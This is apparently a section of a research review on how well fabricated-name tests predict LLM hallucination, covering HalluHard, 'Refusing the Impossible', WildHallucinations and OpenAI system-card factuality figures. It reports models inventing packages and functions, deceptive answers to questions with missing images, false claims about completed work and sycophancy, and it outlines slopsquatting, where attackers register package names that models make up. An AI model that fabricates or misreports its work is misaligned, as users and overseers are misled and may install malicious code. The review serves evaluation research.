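HalluHard's programming questions ask for code in Python, R, Scala and Elixir. A reply fails if it installs or imports a package that doesn't exist, or uses a function or option that its package doesn't have. Without web search, the failure rate was 26% for Claude Opus 4.5, 32% for GPT-5.2 with thinking and 71% for GPT-5-nano. These rates are shares of whole replies, so they can't be compared with the rates for research claims.

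False function calls outnumbered invented packages. As with papers, models are more accurate about the names of real packages than about their contents. Failure rates also tended to be higher in less widely used programming languages. GPT-5 without thinking failed in 29% of its Python replies and 63% of its Scala replies.

Invented packages carry an extra danger because an attacker can register a name that models often make up, and a programmer who follows the model's instructions then installs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, and they usually study it by asking models for ordinary code and counting the nonexistent packages in the replies. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) instead put the nonexistent name in the request. In one prompt, they asked for help with "dotenv-vault-lite", which is not in npm, the main registry of JavaScript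 packages. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a set of options and a security tip, and 16 of the 17 models tested treated the package as real.

The benchmark has 270 impossible requests. Some name a nonexistent package or feature, and others ask for something that mathematics rules out, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. It also has 91 solvable controls, each made by changing an impossible request as little as possible. The 17 open models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests. They refused a control only once in 1,547 replies, so general caution does not explain the better scores here, although it did explain Llama 2's better scores on legal questions.

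The controls let us compare accepting a false name with inventing one, because a model that fabricates on a control has introduced the false package or function itself.

| Model | Fabricated on impossible requests | Fabricated on solvable controls |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 29% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 0% |
| Devstral-Small-2 24B | 58% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66% | 11% |
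| CodeLlama 7B | 90% | 16% |

Across all 17 models, the two rates have a Pearson correlation of 0.64. Dasu and colleagues conclude that the impossible requests measure a general disposition to fabricate, not just a reaction to trick questions. The correlation is the most direct support in these studies for the idea that models that more often accept invented names also tend to invent more names themselves. But with so few models, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.23 to 0.86.

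The correlation comes mainly from a difference between two groups. The six models that accepted the most impossible requests (66% to 90%) fabricated on 4% to 16% of the controls. Ten of the other eleven fabricated on 2% or less, whether they accepted 27% of the impossible requests or 58%. With 91 controls, 2% is only two replies, so the test can't rank those ten models. It does suggest that a model with a very high rate on impossible requests is more likely to fabricate in ordinary code.

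MiniMax-M3 is the exception, with the best result on impossible requests but a 9% hallucination rate on the controls. On eight of the controls, it ran out of space while still reasoning, and Dasu and colleagues generally count an unfinished reply as a hallucination. If it had actually invented something on only one control, the overall correlation would rise to about 0.8.

Models fabricated on 54% of the impossible requests and 5% of the controls, so here the test with false premises greatly overstates how often a model invents things for an ordinary request. Fan and colleagues found that such a test understates fabrication for little-known artworks and papers. No single correction could therefore turn a false acceptance rate into a fabrication rate in both cases.

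The correlation also covers the mathematical impossibilities, which larger models handle much better. The hallucination rate on those fell from 84% in models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in models of at least 80 billion, while the rate for nonexistent packages and features fell only from 88% to 61%. A model could therefore improve its total score considerably by learning more computer science and still accept most of the invented names.

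### When the user really does supply the false name

People sometimes ask a chatbot to summarise a paper whose title they have misremembered, or to explain a package that an out-of-date tutorial seems to recommend. A clerk may paste in a citation and ask whether the case exists. These questions are fictitious-entity probes, even if the user doesn't know it, so the false acceptance rate directly measures the relevant error.

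The requests in a test still have to resemble those of real users. Dasu and colleagues found that models fabricated on 64% of impossible requests presented as work on internal documentation, but on only 43% of those presented as coming from someone learning the language. Each request was presented in only one way, so differences between the requests may explain part of the gap. Even so, a test made of casual questions could make a model look safer than it would be inside a company's programming tools.

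A misremembered title is also usually close to a real one. In *Refusing the Impossible*, models caught 86% of misspelt package names but fabricated in 94% of replies about correctly spelled, nonexistent npm packages. They may likewise do better with a slightly wrong title than with one a tester made up. The most useful reply would give the user the correct title, but a score that only records whether the model accepted the false one doesn't measure this.

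Models also encounter names that they invented earlier in a conversation. In HalluHard's research conversations, 20% of the incorrect references in the first answers from GPT-5.2 with thinking off appeared again in later answers. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figure was 4%. By the later answers, the false reference was already in the text the model was reading, as an invented name is in a probe, so the model had another chance to detect the error.

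Someone who finds one of the 146,932 invented references in a published paper may well ask a chatbot what the cited work says. A model that recognises false titles would help that reader, even if the same model would have invented the reference when the paper's author asked for sources.

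## Real conversations: fabrication about the things users ask

The most direct way to judge tests with invented names would be to compare models' false acceptance rates with their error rates in real conversations. Developers have the records of most of those conversations, so outsiders can rarely make the comparison. Partial evidence comes from one public collection of conversations and from OpenAI's reports on its own models.

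### Names from a million conversations

*WILDHALLUCINATIONS* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 15 models on names that people had typed into chatbots. The names came from WildChat, a dataset of one million conversations. The researchers used language models to pick out proper nouns from users' English messages and remove ambiguous ones. They then searched Google for each name, saved the text of up to ten pages, and dropped names with no usable page. The 7,917 remaining names range from the Vietnam War to Jeyam Driving School. For 52% of them, the saved pages included no Wikipedia article, so a test based on Wikipedia, such as the short questions in HalluLens, would miss about half of them.

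Each model had to write a paragraph giving the information it had about the entity, instead of answering the user's own question. The person who mentioned the driving school, for example, may have wanted help with an advertisement. Another model split each paragraph into claims and checked them against the saved pages.

The pages supported 92% of GPT-4o's claims. Its paragraphs contained about 27 claims each, though, so of its paragraphs on the 5,891 entities that all five leading models described, only 40% were free of unsupported claims. The checker was somewhat too strict. In a manual review of three models' results, 19% to 27% of the claims it rejected were not mistakes. But many claims were trivial, such as that the University of Cambridge is a university, and these raise the share of supported claims.

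Zhao and colleagues compared eight models on entities with and without a Wikipedia page, and all eight wrote fewer fully correct paragraphs about those without one. The drop was largest for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Declining to answer counts as a failure, so models would also score lower if they declined more often when an entity had no page. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o declined only 3% and 5% of all requests, so most of their drop probably came from false claims.

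HalluLens also tested three of the models, which allows a small comparison between invented names and entities from real conversations. The two studies may have used different releases of Mistral 7B.

| Model | Invented names accepted (HalluLens) | Real entities: declined | Real entities: unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40% | 27% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 5% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 1% | 25% |

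The models that accepted more invented names also made more unsupported claims, but three models would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The probes correctly identify Mistral 7B as the worst, but they are less helpful for choosing between Haiku and GPT-4o. Haiku's small lead comes largely from declining the harder entities. On the entities that all five leading models described, 6.3% of Haiku's claims were unsupported, compared with 4.9% of GPT-4o's.

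### Error rates on production-like prompts

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on how the company tested the model before release, describes a test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A second language model, with web access, looked for minor and major factual errors in the replies. People who independently checked its claims agreed with it 75% of the time, and OpenAI found that it tended to catch more errors than they did. The table gives the results with web search on, from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

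| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

These rates cover all factual errors, including those from misread or outdated sources, not only fabrication. Of the four models, HalluLens tested only GPT-4o, which accepted 42% of the invented names. That is more than three times the share of its claims that contained an error on production-like prompts. One model isn't enough to compare how the two measures rank models, but the gap is another reason not to treat a false acceptance rate as an error rate in ordinary use.

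OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, repeats the test and finds that GPT-5.2 does as well as its predecessors or slightly better. According to the news site Aigazine, the card's charts show errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims and major errors in 5.8% of its replies, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5 thinking. The later GPT-5 figures are about 75% lower for wrong claims but about 50% higher for replies with a major error. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader, the way it counts claims, or the model itself. Whatever the reason, error rates from different cards are not comparable, and a fair check of probe scores would need production rates from a single round of testing.

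Later reports contain less about ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no section on factual errors among its baseline safety tests. For GPT-5.5 Instant, Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists only relative improvements, such as 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. That reduction could be from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to just under 1%.

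OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported an error. It counts how often Astra makes any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both. But OpenAI chose these conversations because models are prone to hallucinate in them, and it warns that the results don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

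OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a more prominent figure for Astra, a score of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do, rather than about people, papers or events, because the post lists it under alignment and reports nearby that Astra is three times less likely to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two figures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed Astra's figure to 2% on launch day and later restored 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

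### The comparison that is missing

The hallucination sections of the cards for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra include no test with invented names, so they give no false acceptance rate to compare with the same models' production error rates. That comparison is needed to show whether such tests predict fabrication in actual use. Unless Anthropic or Google has published both figures for its own models, nobody outside the developers can make that comparison.

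OpenAI has compared a fixed test with real use for another behaviour, sycophancy, which is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. The GPT-5 card reports that GPT-5 main scored 0.052 on a fixed set of prompts, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones, so the fixed test predicted the size of the improvement quite well. A developer could check a test with invented names in the same way.

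The GPT-5.4 card describes a method that could allow such a check before release. OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.2, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each. OpenAI used these replies to estimate how often the new model would break its rules or deceive users. If a grader also counted factual errors in the replies, OpenAI could compare that count with the same model's false acceptance rate.

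The closest substitutes in the existing cards are tests of whether the model notices that something is missing. In one, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images and counted how often the model answered anyway. Another is AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' collection of unanswerable questions. The table compares these tests with results on real questions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
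|---|---|---|
| Missing image: deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench: failed to abstain | 56% | 47% |
| SimpleQA without web search: wrong | 46% | 40% |
| Production-like prompts with web search: claims with an error | 12.7% | 4.5% |

Every rate fell, but neither the missing-image test, where errors fell by about 90%, nor AbstentionBench, where they fell by about 16%, closely predicted the 65% fall in the production-like rate. Some of the gain on missing images probably came from training on similar tasks, in which OpenAI removed important content from requests and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete the task.

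GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on the questions with missing images, answering more of them, but its deception rate in real traffic was lower.

| Test | GPT-5.1 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict answer format | 34% | 89% |
| Missing image, flexible answer format | 34% | 54% |
| Deception in real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts that required a particular format, such as a single integer, which prevented the model from pointing out the missing image. But the rate also rose when the format was flexible. The figure for real traffic comes from monitors that read the model's reasoning, and it covers false claims about completed work as well as fabricated facts and citations. It is therefore only a rough guide to fabrication. If Aigazine's figures are right, though, factual errors on production-like prompts also fell, from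 1.5% of claims to 0.8%.

These results show that a model can get worse at noticing that something is missing while becoming more reliable in ordinary use, so judging a training change by one artificial test can mislead. They don't show how a test with invented names would have performed, because a missing image is different from an invented name.

### What web search changes

In most invented-name tests, the model can't look anything up. ChatGPT searches the web by default, but many programs that other developers build on OpenAI's models do not. The same model can therefore have very different error rates in different products.

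Fan and colleagues measured the difference on their long questions. The table gives hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and for GPT-5.2 with thinking.

| Subject | GPT-5.2: no search | GPT-5.2: search | Opus 4.5: no search | Opus 4.5: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
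| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut GPT-5.2's by about 30%. The small increases for GPT-5.2 on law and Opus on programming could be due to chance. Opus did worse than GPT-5.2 from memory but better with search, so a buyer who relied on the closed-book results would have chosen the wrong model for a product that searches, even though the test used realistic questions. A closed-book test with invented names is an even less certain guide to such a product, because it differs in its questions as well as in its lack of search.

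On research questions, search fixed most of the reference problems but fewer of the content problems. It cut reference failures to 6% or 7% of claims in both models, but 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's still had unsupported content. The share of claims with a sound reference but unsupported content fell from about 45% to 23% for Opus, but only from 46% to 45% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 cited many more sound references with search, so a smaller proportion of them failed on content, but users saw about as many such claims as before.

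Fan and colleagues point out that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Claude also cited more encyclopaedic sources and fewer research papers than GPT. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read in full.

A model with search can handle an invented name more easily than a rare real one because, as Jung and Gonen noticed, a search for the invented name often returns nothing. They add that search is less useful in languages other than English, where a search for a real thing may return so little that the model declines to discuss it. In areas such as health and national security, privacy rules may prevent a product from searching at all, so a closed-book test is a better match for those products.

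Results for two models in Zhao and colleagues' study suggest that search can also make a model more willing to answer. Llama 3 8B declined 9% of requests and made about 27 claims per paragraph, of which 21% were unsupported. Perplexity AI's Sonar-Small, a Llama 3 model of the same size with web search, declined 2% and made about 45 claims per paragraph, of which 16% were unsupported. Sonar-Small had a lower error rate per claim, but its average paragraph contained about seven unsupported claims, compared with about six for Llama 3 8B.

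Models can also find the right page and still misreport it. Zhao and colleagues examined 119 unsupported claims by two other models with web search, Command R and Command R+. In 44% of cases, the search found the right information but the model misreported it. Irrelevant search results caused only 4%. Current models probably read sources more accurately than these two from 2024, but the content failures in HalluHard show that GPT-5.2 still had the problem.

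A closed-book probe can therefore make a product with search look either worse or better than it is. The table shows two imaginary products.

| Product | Invented names accepted, closed-book | Invented names accepted, with search | Obscure real questions answered wrongly, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 3% | 10% |
| Q | 5% | 2% | 25% |

Product P's model often guesses from memory, but it reads web pages carefully and detects when a search finds nothing. Its closed-book score is 40%, while its error rate on real questions is 10%. Product Q's model rarely guesses from memory, but when a search returns a few pages about a little-known painter, it answers the question and makes up whatever the pages leave out. Its closed-book score is 5%, while its error rate on real questions is 25%.

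Running the probes with search on would not solve the problem. Both products would nearly pass, mostly because searches for the invented names would return nothing, and Q would still look slightly better. To compare the products, a tester would need real but obscure names for which search returns a few incomplete pages.

### How often users name things that don't exist

A false acceptance rate directly describes only the questions that name something nonexistent. How much those questions add to total fabrication depends on how common they are, which neither Zhao and colleagues nor the hallucination sections of OpenAI's cards estimate.

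WildHallucinations can't supply the figure because it excludes names without usable web pages, and most invented names would be among them. Counting the excluded names wouldn't supply it either, because some would belong to real things with little presence on the web, such as a user's own small business, and others to characters in a story the user was writing. A researcher would have to read the conversations to find the cases where a user wrongly believed something existed.

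The arithmetic shows why the figure matters. Let *s* be the share of questions that name something nonexistent, *a* the false acceptance rate, and *e* the share of all other questions that lead to a fabrication. Then:

*share of questions that lead to a fabrication* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *e*

Suppose users ask 1,000 questions, the false acceptance rate is 30%, and the model fabricates on 10% of all other questions.

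| Share naming something nonexistent | Fabrications about those things | Other fabrications | Nonexistent things as a share of all fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 99 | 3% |
| 5% | 15 | 95 | 14% |
| 20% | 60 | 80 | 43% |

If the share is 1%, eliminating every accepted invented name reduces the total only from 102 fabrications to 99, and a model that accepted all ten invented names would produce 109. At that share, the false acceptance rate has almost no direct effect on what users experience. It can still be informative if it predicts *e*, the fabrication rate on everything else. The correlation between abstention on invented and rare concepts is one reason to think it might.

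The same reasoning puts a limit on how much invented names could have contributed to OpenAI's results. GPT-5 thinking made a major error in 4.8% of its replies to production-like prompts. If 1% of those prompts had named something nonexistent and the model had accepted every one as real, those prompts would account for about a fifth of the replies with major errors. If it had accepted only 10% of them, they would account for about 2%.

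The share will probably be much higher in some products, such as a tool that checks citations for a court.

Averages can hide errors about obscure real things in the same way. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 with browsing had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law and academic essays. With web search on, the same model had an average rate of 38% in HalluHard. Part of the gap comes from HalluHard's difficult questions, citation requirement and strict judge. The mix of questions also affects the average. Suppose 5% of users' questions are about obscure things and a model gets 30% of those wrong, but only 0.5% of the rest. Its average error rate would be about 2%, but a user who asked only about obscure things, such as local painters and little-cited papers, would get wrong answers 30% of the time.
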